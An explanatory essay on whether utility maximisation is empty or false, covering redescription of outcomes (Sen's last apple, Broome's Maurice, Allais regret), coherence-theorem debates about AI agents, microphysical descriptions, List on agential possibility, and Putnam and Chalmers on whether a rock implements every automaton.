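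In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts the division or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expected this would offer the smallest amount possible. In experiments across a range of cultures, players rarely behaved this way. They also seemed to care about things like fairness and honour. These results refute the claim that players maximise their monetary payoffs in this game, but an economist can still say that they maximise a utility function that includes fairness.

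Some people prefer a certain $10 to a 2 per cent chance of $1,000, although the gamble pays $20 on average. They are not maximising expected money, but they may still be maximising expected utility. For instance, if the utility of a sum is its square root, the certain $10 has a utility of about 3.2, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.02 × 31.6, or about 0.6.

Some economists still defend payoff maximisation as a rough rule for cases where the stakes are high and people have had time to learn. Experiments can test that claim. By contrast, Hodgson thinks that utility maximisation does not explain any behaviour, because it fits all behaviour, and that its apparent predictions come from extra assumptions about what people value. He adds that it is not true by definition, since people might be maximising nothing, though we could never find this out by observing them.

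GARP tests an intermediate assumption, that utility depends only on the goods or money in the bundle, in some unspecified way. Hodgson would reply that utility also depends on a person's surroundings, which are never exactly the same twice, so a defender of rationality can attribute any failure to a change in them. This is logically correct, but the defender must then give up the assumption being tested. The explanation is also strained when someone has made 25 similar choices on the same screen.

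### Do coherence theorems constrain real agents?

Writers on AI use the term "coherence theorems" for results like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, usually together with money pumps. They suggest that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk giving up things it values and getting nothing in return. Shah's argument that every policy maximises some utility function over histories started a long dispute about whether these theorems imply anything about how real agents behave.

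One reply to Shah is that a utility function covers everything an agent would do, including in situations that never arise. Each choice in a circular pattern among apples, pears and quinces makes sense by itself, but no utility function over the fruits fits all the choices together. Knowing an agent's whole policy is still not quite enough, because the trivial utility function fits a whole policy too. The same outcomes must also occur in different situations. When resources are limited, it is often easy to say what those outcomes are. If we assume that a bacterium needs food and has little energy to spare, we can count it as a failure when the bacterium burns energy without getting closer to food. Shah accepts that the theorems have content once we add such assumptions. He was criticising an argument whose only assumption about an AI system was that it was intelligent.

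Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, asks how outcomes must be defined for the theorems to rule out any observed behaviour. He considers an agent that pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are trajectories (whole histories of the world), the agent may simply prefer histories that contain this round trip. If they are states (snapshots of the world at one moment), the agent has spent $150 to return to its starting state and looks incoherent.

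Ngo gives several reasons not to always define preferences over states. No theorem requires an agent to care about states rather than trajectories, or to keep the same utility function over time. Many ordinary goals are also about trajectories. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and there may be no single snapshot of the world that shows whether they succeeded. A musician may want to play a whole song, and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

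The traveller also never returns to exactly the same state, because they are older and have new memories. We can call the trip incoherent only if we decide that these differences don't matter. Ngo concludes that formal coherence is a poor guide to how real agents will behave, and prefers to ask directly whether they pursue goals. He later lost confidence in his definitions of coherence over states and trajectories, but not in the broad argument.

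Grace agrees that an observer can interpret any behaviour as coherent, but denies that this makes the theorems irrelevant. Something inside an agent produces its behaviour, and if its internal preferences conflict, it has a reason to change them, even if its behaviour looks coherent from outside. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay. The other is stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same for now, but we should expect the second couple to eventually settle their argument and drive off.

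Grace also describes an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It pays $2 more for an upgrade that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. One could say that the program likes agreeing to offers, in which case it has done well. But if it prefers its owner to have more money and a better membership, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards, which gives it a reason to become more consistent.

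She expects such an agent to end up with a tidier version of the preferences it had. If it used to value a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to come to value some exact sequence of trades. It would also waste less effort working against itself, so it would pursue its goals more effectively. Some coherent agents merely twitch, but that doesn't make them a likely result of this process.

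This argument is probabilistic, so it depends on how strong the pressure to reform is. According to AI Impacts, an agent will reform only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to care, responds to the loss by becoming more coherent, and can change its own preferences. Humans often don't meet these conditions. Grace notes that people still make the choices Allais described, even after hundreds of thousands of years of human evolution. Her argument also assumes that agents have preferences distinct from their behaviour, and she admits that it is not obvious what in an agent would count as such a preference. If the twitching robot has no such preferences, the argument does not apply to it.

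The dispute mattered for forecasts about AI. If coherence theorems fit all behaviour, the argument for danger that Shah criticised needs a separate reason to think that AI systems will care about the state of the world, not just about performing certain actions. Training may supply that reason, because developers often grade systems on the results they achieve, which discourages the systems from going round in circles and wasting resources. Shah thought that people were likely to build AI systems that pursue goals, but he based this on what people want from machines, not on a theorem.

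## When are two outcomes the same outcome?

Suppose someone chooses an apple over a pear, a pear over a quince, and a quince over an apple. They have contradicted themselves only if the apple they took is the same outcome as the apple they turned down. Hodgson explains how a defender of rationality can always deny that the two are the same, because they will differ in some way, if only in when they were offered. The person then prefers the first apple to the pear, the pear to the quince, and the quince to the second apple, which is an ordinary ranking.

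Philosophers call this redescribing, or reindividuating, the outcomes. Sometimes it is clearly right, because people care about things that a crude description leaves out. But redescribing the outcomes can make behaviour count as rational equally well when the new description isn't right.

### The last apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, imagines a guest at a dinner table with one apple left in the fruit basket. She would like it, but she takes nothing because it would be rude to take the last one. Had there been two apples, she would have taken one. If x is having nothing, y is the apple and z is a second apple, then:

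- from {x, y} she chooses x;
- from {x, y, z} she chooses y.

This breaks a basic condition on choice, that someone who picks an option from a menu should still pick it when other options are removed. No utility function over x, y and z makes both choices strictly best, because one requires u(x) > u(y) and the other u(y) > u(x).

We can remove the conflict by splitting y into two outcomes. If "an apple when another is left" has a utility of 2, "nothing" has 1 and "the last apple" has 0, the guest picks the best available outcome both times.

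An extra option can also change what someone believes. In another of Sen's examples, a person accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would decline if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, distinguish this case from politeness because the longer menu gives the person new information about the host. Tea with someone who offers cocaine is fairly obviously a different outcome from tea with someone who, as far as the guest knows, doesn't.

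### Rome, the mountains or home

The philosopher John Broome's example is Maurice, whose preferences go in a circle. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks that turning down the mountains to sit at home would be cowardly. Writing ≻ for "is preferred to", we have

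home ≻ Rome ≻ mountains ≻ home.

No three numbers fit this. If we split "home" according to what he turned down, we get

home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountains ≻ home with cowardice,

and the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0 will do.

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, compares Maurice with an investor called Herb, whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. If we split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", Herb's preferences become as orderly as Maurice's. Relabelling can remove any cycle of preferences this way. If we label every option with its date and the alternatives on offer, no outcome recurs, and we are back to the trivial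 utility function, which gives a point to each outcome the person chose.

### Two kinds of nothing

In the Allais choices, many people prefer a sure $2,400 (lottery 2) to a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of nothing (lottery 1), yet prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 (lottery 3) to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 (lottery 4). Let nothing have a utility of 0. After we cancel the 66 per cent chance of $2,400 that lotteries 1 and 2 share, the two preferences require

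0.34 u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) and 0.33 u(2,500) > 0.34 u(2,400),

which is impossible.

The usual redescription appeals to regret. Someone who gets nothing in lottery 1 has given up a sure prize and will regret it, while someone who gets nothing in lottery 3 would probably have got nothing anyway. So we split "nothing" into "nothing" and "nothing after giving up a sure prize". Let ordinary "nothing" be worth 0, $2,400 be worth 100 and $2,500 be worth 104. Lottery 3 then has an expected utility of 34.32 and beats lottery 4, which has 34. Lottery 2 is worth 100. Lottery 1 is worth 0.33 × 104 + 0.66 × 100 = 100.32, plus one hundredth of the utility of "nothing after giving up a sure prize", so it loses to lottery 2 if that utility is below −32. At −50, for instance, lottery 1 is worth 99.82.

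The decision theorist Howard Raiffa described this reply in 1968 without endorsing it, and complained that "no longer is zero the same as zero". Baccelli and Mongin add that the redescription leaves out some of the regret. A person prone to regret should also feel some after taking the sure $2,400 and learning that their ticket would have won $2,500. Once we count regret everywhere, the result depends on how the various regrets balance. Baccelli and Mongin also reworked the example using economists' existing formal theories of regret and disappointment, and found that these theories can either keep the threatened axiom or reproduce the Allais choices, but not both.

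We can also leave the description of the outcomes alone and conclude that the chooser made a mistake. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that Savage violated his own theory when he first met the problem, then persuaded himself that he had made an error. Two people could therefore make the same Allais choices, one because of a settled dislike of regret and the other by a mistake they would want to correct.

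### Broome's rule

Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Herb's distinction fails this test because the other shares on offer don't affect what Fiat will pay him. Maurice's passes if staying at home really would be cowardly, because cowardice makes an outcome worse.

Broome's rule blocks the smoker's trivial utility function, which rewards smoking on Monday and abstaining on Wednesday and so treats smoking on the two evenings as different outcomes. The rule counts them as the same outcome unless something about Wednesday gives her a reason to abstain. If they are the same, no utility function over just "smoking" and "abstaining" makes both of her choices strictly best. However, the rule does not exclude the function that gives everything the same value, because it restricts which preferences a person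 may have, and someone who is indifferent to everything has none. To exclude that function, we would also have to claim that some things are worth preferring.

Applying the rule requires a judgement about which reasons are good ones. Broome thought this was unavoidable, and used it against a view called moderate Humeanism, after the philosopher David Hume, who wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. A moderate Humean agrees that no preference is irrational by itself, but holds that a set of preferences is irrational if they are inconsistent with one another. Broome argued that if people may distinguish outcomes however they like, any set of preferences is consistent, so the consistency requirement excludes nothing. Limiting the distinctions they may draw means accepting that some particular preferences are irrational, such as Herb's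 preference between his two kinds of Fiat share, which a moderate Humean denies.

The rule is also harder to apply than it looks. Filipović alters the story so that Maurice, if he stays at home, will watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having refused to climb one. It isn't obvious whether feeling silly justifies splitting "home" into two outcomes, or why it would if Herb's hatred does not. To decide, we would have to know whether it is rational for Maurice to care, which is what we wanted the rule to tell us. Commentators disagree even about the original case. Filipović thinks the rule lets Maurice distinguish two ways of staying at home, while Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reads it as making them one outcome.

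### Letting the person decide

The philosopher James Dreier objected that a good reason might not be the person's own reason. A guest who leaves the last apple may not have been thinking about politeness, in which case politeness doesn't make her choices consistent. Dreier proposed instead that we distinguish outcomes when the person actually prefers one to the other.

This gives a test that Maurice could fail. He supposedly prefers home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to the mountains, so he should also prefer home without cowardice to the mountains. He can never face that choice, because turning down the mountains makes staying at home cowardly. But Dreier thinks Maurice can imagine the choice and report what he would prefer. If he would still go mountaineering, or if he had never noticed that his choices went in a circle, his inconsistency is real.

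Mamou found a case where the test goes wrong. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she picks the mountains over home, and she loves Rome even more, so she picks Rome over the mountains. But she gets homesick if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, so she picks home over Rome. Her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet she fails his test because she would not prefer home to the mountains under any description. She would pass a version that split "Rome" instead. An observer must therefore already know which outcome is affected by the alternatives, or question her about every outcome.

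Herb causes the opposite problem. As Filipović points out, he may well prefer "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen, and have every other imaginary preference that Dreier asks for. He would then pass Dreier's test, as would any circular chooser with a suitable set of feelings. So the test excludes the trivial utility function for a robot that merely twitches, provided we can tell that the robot has no preferences, but not for someone who really has the odd preferences the function describes. Dreier's view keeps the theory formal, in that nobody has to judge whether a preference is sensible, but an observer can no longer apply the theory to behaviour alone.

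Asking people doesn't always work either. Baccelli and Mongin say an observer would need to find out both whether the person distinguishes the outcomes as the theorist does and whether the person ranks them as the theorist supposes. A dinner guest can easily answer both questions. Someone who made the Allais choices may say they wanted to avoid regret, but this doesn't show that they think of the losing ticket as two different outcomes. Baccelli and Mongin still think that Dreier's is the best of the proposed limits, and that Broome's is a stopgap when asking is impractical and the reason is easy to guess.

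Mamou would move the problem out of decision theory. On this view, decision theory assumes that the description of the outcomes includes everything the person cares about, and is used only to check whether their preferences are consistent under that description. Choosing the description requires a separate theory, which nobody has yet written. Maurice can say that either three outcomes or four capture what matters to him, but he has to choose one description.

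An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shows how much depends on that missing theory. Participants were asked to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, most preferred a one-third chance that nobody would die to 400 certain deaths. Psychologists usually call this inconsistent, because if 200 of the 600 are saved, 400 die. Mamou notes that they are assuming the participants cared only about how many people lived and died. Although it seems safe here, this is an assumption about what the participants valued.

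Mamou's division of labour saves the formal theory by narrowing its role. If the missing theory allows any distinction a person finds relevant, it allows Herb's labels, and his preferences are no longer circular. Filipović thinks every limit based on the person's own interests will have this weakness, because the same interests determine both what counts as an outcome and how the outcomes rank, so the two will hardly ever conflict.

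### Can choices be inconsistent by themselves?

Sen himself drew a more radical conclusion from the apple example. He called the idea of internal consistency "essentially confused", and argued that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. A guest who wants fruit but also wants to be polite can sensibly take nothing from one menu and an apple from a longer one, but the same choices would be a mistake for someone who only wants fruit.

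It also follows that someone can satisfy the condition on menus and still fail by her own standards. For example, a guest who is trying to be polite might absent-mindedly take the last apple at every dinner.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn a person's values by watching them. The observer wanted to use consistent choices as evidence of values, but if Sen is right, they need to know something about the values before they can tell whether the choices are consistent. They need that knowledge to reject a trivial utility function, for example by pointing out that the smoker was trying to stop, and no purely formal theory can replace it.

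The economists Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura tried to bring Sen's examples back within a formal theory by adding a rule of conduct that removes forbidden options from each menu before the person chooses. For the dinner guest, it removes the apple when there is only one. Baccelli and Mongin think this improves on ad hoc relabelling, but find that the condition on menus then holds only trivially. It would require the guest to take the apple again only if that were still permitted, and the rule forbids it. The theory allows her polite behaviour but doesn't imply it, and somebody has to supply the rule of conduct from outside the theory.

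Filipović recommends not splitting outcomes by what the person turned down. Staying at home counts as the same outcome whatever Maurice refused in order to do it. His preferences then remain circular, and Filipović accepts that circular preferences can sometimes be rational, so transitivity is not a universal requirement. One argument for not splitting outcomes is that doing so doesn't protect anyone from a money pump. A trader can charge Maurice a little to swap the mountains for Rome, a little more to swap Rome for home, and then offer him the mountains. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays again and ends up back where he started. Broome thought this was unfair, like stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović replies that the trader has used no trick and needs to know nothing that Maurice doesn't.

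This limit rules out labels such as "when the alternative is Volkswagen", but not the trivial utility function. Filipović allows an outcome to include its history, so that $100 received as a gift differs from $100 stolen. If an outcome may also include the date, then smoking on Monday and smoking on Wednesday are different outcomes, and the trivial utility function still fits the smoker's choices.

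### Empty or false

Critics have turned these difficulties into a dilemma. If outcomes are just goods or sums of money, the claim that everyone maximises utility is false, as choices like Maurice's and violations of the generalised axiom show. If outcomes can be described as finely as we like, the claim is true of everyone but empty, because at the finest description nothing happens twice and so no two choices can conflict. Tversky wrote in 1975 that without limits on interpretation, expected utility theory "becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". It is normatively empty because people get no guidance from a rule they cannot break.

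In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper argues that the claim that utility maximisation explains all human action faces a related dilemma. Either all behaviour confirms the claim, which makes it vacuous, or a more detailed version contradicts itself by treating maximising utility both as an aim people weigh against others and as not such an aim. Piper proposes restricting the claim's scope, and the argument does not challenge its use in areas such as investment and insurance.

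Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* makes a similar point about people who give extra weight to the worst that could happen. Buchak had argued earlier that if we describe outcomes too finely, we can attribute almost any utilities and any beliefs to such a person, and if we describe them too coarsely, no expected utility function fits. Richard Pettigrew then found a description in between, which labels each prize with the gamble it came from and adjusts its utility accordingly. Buchak accepts that this description works but shows that it has drawbacks.

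Suppose a cautious woman called Rhoda is offered a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of a prize worth 3 to her, a 30 per cent chance of one worth 5 and a 40 per cent chance of one worth 6. She starts from the worst prize and multiplies each improvement by the square of the probability of getting at least that much, so she values the gamble at 3 + 0.7² × 2 + 0.4² × 1 = 4.14. Its ordinary expected utility is 4.8. Pettigrew's method redescribes the prizes and changes their utilities to 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, whose probability-weighted average is 4.14. The best prize now has the lowest utility. Subtracting 3 from all of Rhoda's original utilities doesn't change her preferences, but the method then gives 0, 2.2 and 1.2, so the worst prize has the lowest utility. Both sets fit her choices equally well, so neither can be trusted to show how she ranks the redescribed prizes.

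The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on decision theory, revised in 2025, describes two responses to the worry about emptiness, one of which is to limit what may count as an outcome. The limits can be normative, like Broome's, or empirical, such as a trade-off between how well a description fits a person's preferences overall and how simple it is. Franz Dietrich and Christian List's framework lets a theorist state such limits openly. It separates properties of the option itself (being an apple), its properties relative to the situation (being the last one in the basket) and properties of the situation (being at someone else's table). The theorist can then say which of these may give a person a reason to choose.

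The other response, which the article links to Francesco Guala, is to accept that everyone fits the theory and use it to organise what we know about a person's beliefs and desires. On this view, we can always find a utility function that fits, and we learn about the person from which outcomes we had to distinguish to find it. For the dinner guest, we had to distinguish taking the last apple from taking any other, which suggests that she will also leave the last pear. But we can't tell from Herb's labels what he would do if someone offered him shares in Toyota.

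## What changes when people are described particle by particle?

The finest possible description of an outcome would list every particle in it. Suppose that such a microphysical description exists for any person and their surroundings at every moment, even though nobody could ever write one out. This only assumes that people consist of the same stuff as everything else. A short argument then makes anyone perfectly rational:

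1. A person's life, together with everything around them, is a sequence of complete physical states, one for each moment.
2. No two of these states are exactly alike.
3. The person therefore never faces the same choice twice or gets the same outcome twice.
4. Tests such as transitivity and GARP find fault by comparing choices that involve the same outcomes, so they have nothing to compare.
5. A utility function that gives 1 to the actual physical history and 0 to every other history ranks what the person did above all the alternatives.

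The philosopher Hilary Putnam supported the second step by arguing that ordinary objects constantly receive light and gravitational effects from natural clocks, so their exact state keeps changing. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) grants this but notes that signals from several sources might cancel out and let an object return to an earlier state. Such a return seems very unlikely for a person.

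Ngo illustrates the third step in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* with an ice cream. If someone refuses an ice cream and then accepts the same offer a second later, we would normally call them inconsistent. But they end up with an ice cream and a memory of refusing one, a state they could not have reached by accepting the first offer. We ignore such differences because they rarely matter to people, but an agent could care enormously about them, or about the pattern of static on a television, without violating any axiom.

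### What physics adds

We don't need physics to make behaviour look rational. The smoker's trivial utility function did it by distinguishing her evenings only by the day of the week. A particle-by-particle description answers a possible objection, that "Monday" and "Wednesday" are just labels we stuck on the same outcome, because there is always a real physical difference between the two evenings. But that difference need not give anyone a reason to smoke on one and abstain on the other, so Broome's rule would still treat them as the same.

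Describing people particle by particle also weakens one way of excluding the trivial utility function. Ng and Russell excluded it by letting rewards depend only on the current state, which works if the same state can occur in different histories. But if a state is a complete physical state, we can give a reward of 1 to every state in the smoker's actual week and 0 to all others. Any other week would include states with no reward, so her actual week again has the highest total.

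Similarly, whether someone cares about single moments or whole histories no longer matters much. An ordinary snapshot of the world wouldn't show whether the author in Ngo's example had found a reader every year for a thousand years. But in a footnote, Ngo considers the objection that the laws of quantum mechanics appear to be reversible. If they are, the exact present state of the universe contains all the information about its past. Preferences over exact states could then encode any preference over histories, and would be just as hard to show to be inconsistent. Ngo sets this aside because predictions about advanced AI shouldn't depend on such low-level features of physics.

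### One option at a time

The fifth step compares the actual history with other histories, but it isn't clear which other histories were available. List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, provides definitions that help here. Let Ω be the set of all histories that the laws of physics allow, and let hₜ be the part of a history h up to time t. The laws are deterministic if, for any two histories h and h′ in Ω and any time t,

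hₜ = h′ₜ implies h = h′.

In other words, two histories that match up to some moment match for ever. At each moment, therefore, physics allows only one continuation.

If the smoker's options are only what physics allows her to do next, she has exactly one option each evening, and she takes it. She is then rational under every utility function, not just a specially chosen one. For example, if each evening without a cigarette is worth a point, her actual week scores only 1 out of 5, but it is still the best available week because it is the only one. Under the trivial utility function, smoking on Wednesday would have been a mistake, but on this reading nothing anyone does could be a mistake, whatever they want.

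The laws of physics may not be deterministic. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, for example, the time at which a uranium atom decays is random. Two histories can then be identical up to some moment and diverge afterwards. But the state at that moment, together with the laws, still fixes the probability of each continuation. The smoker therefore has one set of probabilities over futures instead of one certain future, and she still has nothing to choose between. *Agential possibilities* (List, 2023) makes the same point about free will, which requires alternatives that a person can choose between, not just different results of a random process.

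Suppose we supply two options ourselves, lighting a cigarette or leaving the packet alone. Lighting one leads to one of 1,000 equally likely physical histories, including the actual one, and leaving the packet alone leads to none of them. If the utility function assigns 1 to the actual history and 0 to every other, lighting up has an expected utility of 0.001 and leaving the packet alone has 0, so by that measure she chose correctly. If there are infinitely many possible histories, each with probability zero, the two options tie, but we can break the tie by assigning 1 to every history in which she lights up. The construction therefore works even if the laws of physics are chancy, as long as we supply the options.

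### Where the options come from

A microphysical description doesn't include a person's boundaries, errors or options, so we have to supply them. The laws of physics relate one state to the next. They don't define where a smoker ends and her surroundings begin, for instance whether the smoke in her lungs is part of her. They don't define errors either, since a nerve cell that misfires obeys them as exactly as one that works properly. The smoker's two options, lighting a cigarette and leaving the packet alone, come from a coarser description that includes people and the things they can do.

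List argues that this coarser description is the right one for questions about what a person can do. He calls the state of a person and their everyday surroundings, as a theory of human behaviour would describe it, an agential state. A function σ assigns an agential state to each physical state. The agential state can't change unless the physical state does, but many physical states can share one agential state. Here is a small example with three physical states that the smoker could be in at 9 p.m.:

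| Physical state at 9.00 | Agential state at 9.00 | Physical state at 9.05 | Agential state at 9.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | Craving, packet in pocket | q₁ | Smoking |
| p₂ | Craving, packet in pocket | q₂ | Smoking |
| p₃ | Craving, packet in pocket | q₃ | Not smoking |

Each physical state has only one successor, so the physical level is deterministic. But the agential state "craving, packet in pocket" can lead to smoking or not smoking. List counts an action as possible for an agent if it happens in some agential history that matches the actual one up to that time. Assuming the three cases also share the same agential past, both actions are possible for the smoker at 9 p.m.

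One objection is that the future only looks open because we have left out the details. Her actual physical state, whichever of the three it is, already settles whether she will smoke. List replies that no single notion of possibility applies at every level of description, and that we should take the one for agents from our best theories of human behaviour. These theories explain why people who make appointments usually turn up, or why a taxi driver takes you where you asked to go. Explaining why someone did one thing rather than another presupposes that the person could have done either. List thinks that if we saw people only as heaps of particles, we would miss that their actions have goals. *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics* (2015) uses a similar framework to suggest that regularities involving beliefs and desires may be real patterns rather than illusions caused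 by our ignorance of the physical details.

Not everyone accepts this. Patricia and Paul Churchland have argued that the traditional idea of intentional agency has no place in a scientific view of the world. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) starts from assumptions that List is committed to and builds a simple probabilistic model in which physical determinism does rule out doing otherwise at the agential level. If Gebharter is right, List's defence of free will fails. But anyone who judges that the smoker chose well or badly still has to compare what she did with alternatives, and those come from an agential description even if determinism means she could never have taken them.

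Tests of rationality can also detect inconsistent choices under the coarser description, because agential states can recur. If the smoker is craving a cigarette with a packet in her pocket on both Monday and Wednesday, and smokes only on Monday, she has made different choices in the same situation. However, this depends on how σ groups physical states, which the laws of physics don't determine. There are five ways to sort three physical states into groups, and 203 ways to sort six. If σ put Monday's and Wednesday's cravings in different groups, her choices would be consistent again. List would reject that grouping because it doesn't belong to any good theory of human behaviour. That seems a good reason, but it is a judgement about which explanations are good, and we can't derive it from the particles.

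### Do people want to obey the laws of physics?

One might hope to find a utility function in physics itself. Many physical theories say that a system follows a path that makes a certain quantity, the action, stationary, which means that tiny changes to the path leave it almost unchanged. For a simple mechanical system, the action is

S = ∫ (K − V) dt,

where K is the kinetic energy, V is the potential energy, and the integral runs over the time the path takes. Suppose a 1 kg puck slides 2 metres across frictionless ice in 2 seconds. At a steady 1 metre per second, its action is ½ × 1² × 2 = 1 joule-second. If it covered 1.5 metres in the first second and 0.5 in the second, its action would be ½ × 1.5² + ½ × 0.5² = 1.25. The puck takes the steady path, as if it were trying to keep its action low.

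In an online discussion about whether humans have utility functions, one commenter suggested that we could understand physical systems as having them. On this view, an electron's behaviour follows from a utility function, and so does the behaviour of two electrons, or of the enormous number of particles in a person. The commenter saw no point at which adding particles would make the function disappear. The person who started the discussion agreed that physics can predict both electrons and people. But we wouldn't want an AI system to learn that people are collections of atoms and really want to follow the laws of physics.

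The details of the principle support this reply. The action has the same formula for a person who wants to smoke, a person who wants to stop and a rock, so it can't represent any difference in what they want. The principle also compares only paths that start and finish in the same places at the same times. It can compare different ways for a cigarette to travel from the packet to the smoker's lips, but it can't compare a path that ends at the lips with one that ends in the packet. Physics rules out the alternative paths, so they aren't options that somebody turned down. The principle only loosely resembles maximising, because a stationary action may be a minimum or neither a minimum nor a maximum.

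The commenter's second argument was that there is a fact about what a given person would do in any situation, such as finding a cat in the room, so some function must describe their responses. This is true if the laws of physics are deterministic, but the function is a policy, and many utility functions fit the same policy. Another participant objected that people often act against their values, for example by smoking when they would rather not. The commenter answered that values with no effect on action don't belong in a utility function, and that a person who says they will choose B and then chooses A is choosing A. The participant then asked why we would want a future in which people get more of whatever they strive for, biases included. The question is fair, because if the smoker's utility function is based only on what she does, helping her maximise it means helping her smoke.

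### A perfectly rational rock

The five steps also apply to things that aren't alive, such as a rock on a hillside. The rock's atoms jostle, it warms and cools each day, and it never returns to exactly the same physical state, so its behaviour is never inconsistent. A utility function that gives 1 to the rock's actual history and 0 to every other history ranks lying on the hillside above anything else the rock might have done. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the rock also always takes the best available option, because only one option is physically possible.

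We could treat the rock as choosing well or badly only if we described it as having alternatives, such as rolling down the hill. We could invent such a description, but it wouldn't help explain why the rock is where it is. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, discusses a less obvious case, a chess computer. We can describe it as considering every legal move and choosing the one that scores best on some objective. We can also describe it as following a fixed rule that maps each board position to the next, without mentioning options or goals. The second description seems to explain its play equally well, although List concedes that this description may still implicitly involve choice if we need the objective to state the rule.

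List proposes that we attribute choices to a system only when doing so explains its behaviour clearly better than we could without them. The chess computer, the thermostat and the rock don't qualify. People do, because explaining what they do without mentioning choices is usually hopeless. But the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined perfect physicists who can predict everything from the particles. They might be able to explain human behaviour without mentioning choices, so the proposal needs an account of what they would be missing.

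### Does a rock run every program?

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about computers. In 1988, Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. If running the right program were enough to have a mind, a rock would have one. Putnam concluded that we can't explain the mind as a program.

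Chalmers sets out the proof. Take a machine that switches between states A and B every minute, and a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The machine goes through the sequence ABABABA. Let s₁ be the set of physical states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. Because the rock never repeats a state, these sets don't overlap. Now define

a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇, and b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆.

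The rock goes through the sequence abababa, which matches the machine's. In 1990, the philosopher John Searle similarly claimed that his wall could count as running WordStar, an early word processor, and that what a thing computes depends on the observer.

The proof works much like the argument for the rational rock. Both start from what happened, rely on the fact that no physical state recurs, and then assign labels to fit. Some critics object that a state like *a* is unnatural because it groups unrelated conditions. Chalmers doesn't use this objection because it is hard to distinguish natural from unnatural states objectively. Anyone who dismisses a trivial utility function as unnatural faces the same difficulty.

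Chalmers objects instead that a machine's rule covers what it would do as well as what it does. If A leads to B, an object that implements the machine must move from a to b however it got into a. Had the wind changed at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in neither a nor b. Many machines also have states they don't enter on a given run, and Putnam's labels cover only the states that occurred. A videotape of a person's life could also go through the right sequence, but it could not respond if something different happened.

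Chalmers shows that this reply needs strengthening. An object that contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it, implements every automaton that takes no input, and all the required "would" statements are true of it. Automata with inputs are harder to implement, but an object that also keeps a full record of its inputs implements every automaton whose outward behaviour it shares. If it kept such a record, a device that always outputs zero would count as implementing a program that checks whether each number is prime and then outputs zero anyway.

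Chalmers's solution is to require the machine's state to have several separate parts, each corresponding to a different region of the object. The parts must be able to vary independently and affect one another in the right way. To fake this, every part would need to record the state of all the others. With three parts, the object would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps, which is impossible for a rock. Chalmers admits that such an object is still logically possible and that he hasn't found a satisfactory condition to exclude it.

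*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, in which every open physical system implements, over a limited period, the trace of a particular run of a machine. Chalmers agrees that Putnam's rock reproduces such a trace, but thinks that a trace isn't enough. He acknowledges a puzzle about consciousness, which is that it is hard to believe that disconnecting an idle part of someone's brain, one that would have mattered only in other circumstances, would change their experience. The puzzle is less serious for wants, because saying that the smoker wants to stop is partly a claim about what she would do in other circumstances, such as if someone offered her an easy way to quit.

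### How far the reply carries over

Chalmers's first requirement rules out the utility function in the five steps, which gives 0 to every history except the actual one. If a friend had hidden the smoker's cigarettes, she might have given up or gone out to buy more. The function gives 0 to both histories, so we can't use it to work out which she would have done. The same is true of the rock's function.

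But a trivial utility function built from a whole policy still meets the requirement, because it gets every "would" statement right, including what the smoker would do if her cigarettes were missing. Even a rock has a policy in this sense, since it lies still until something pushes it and then rolls.

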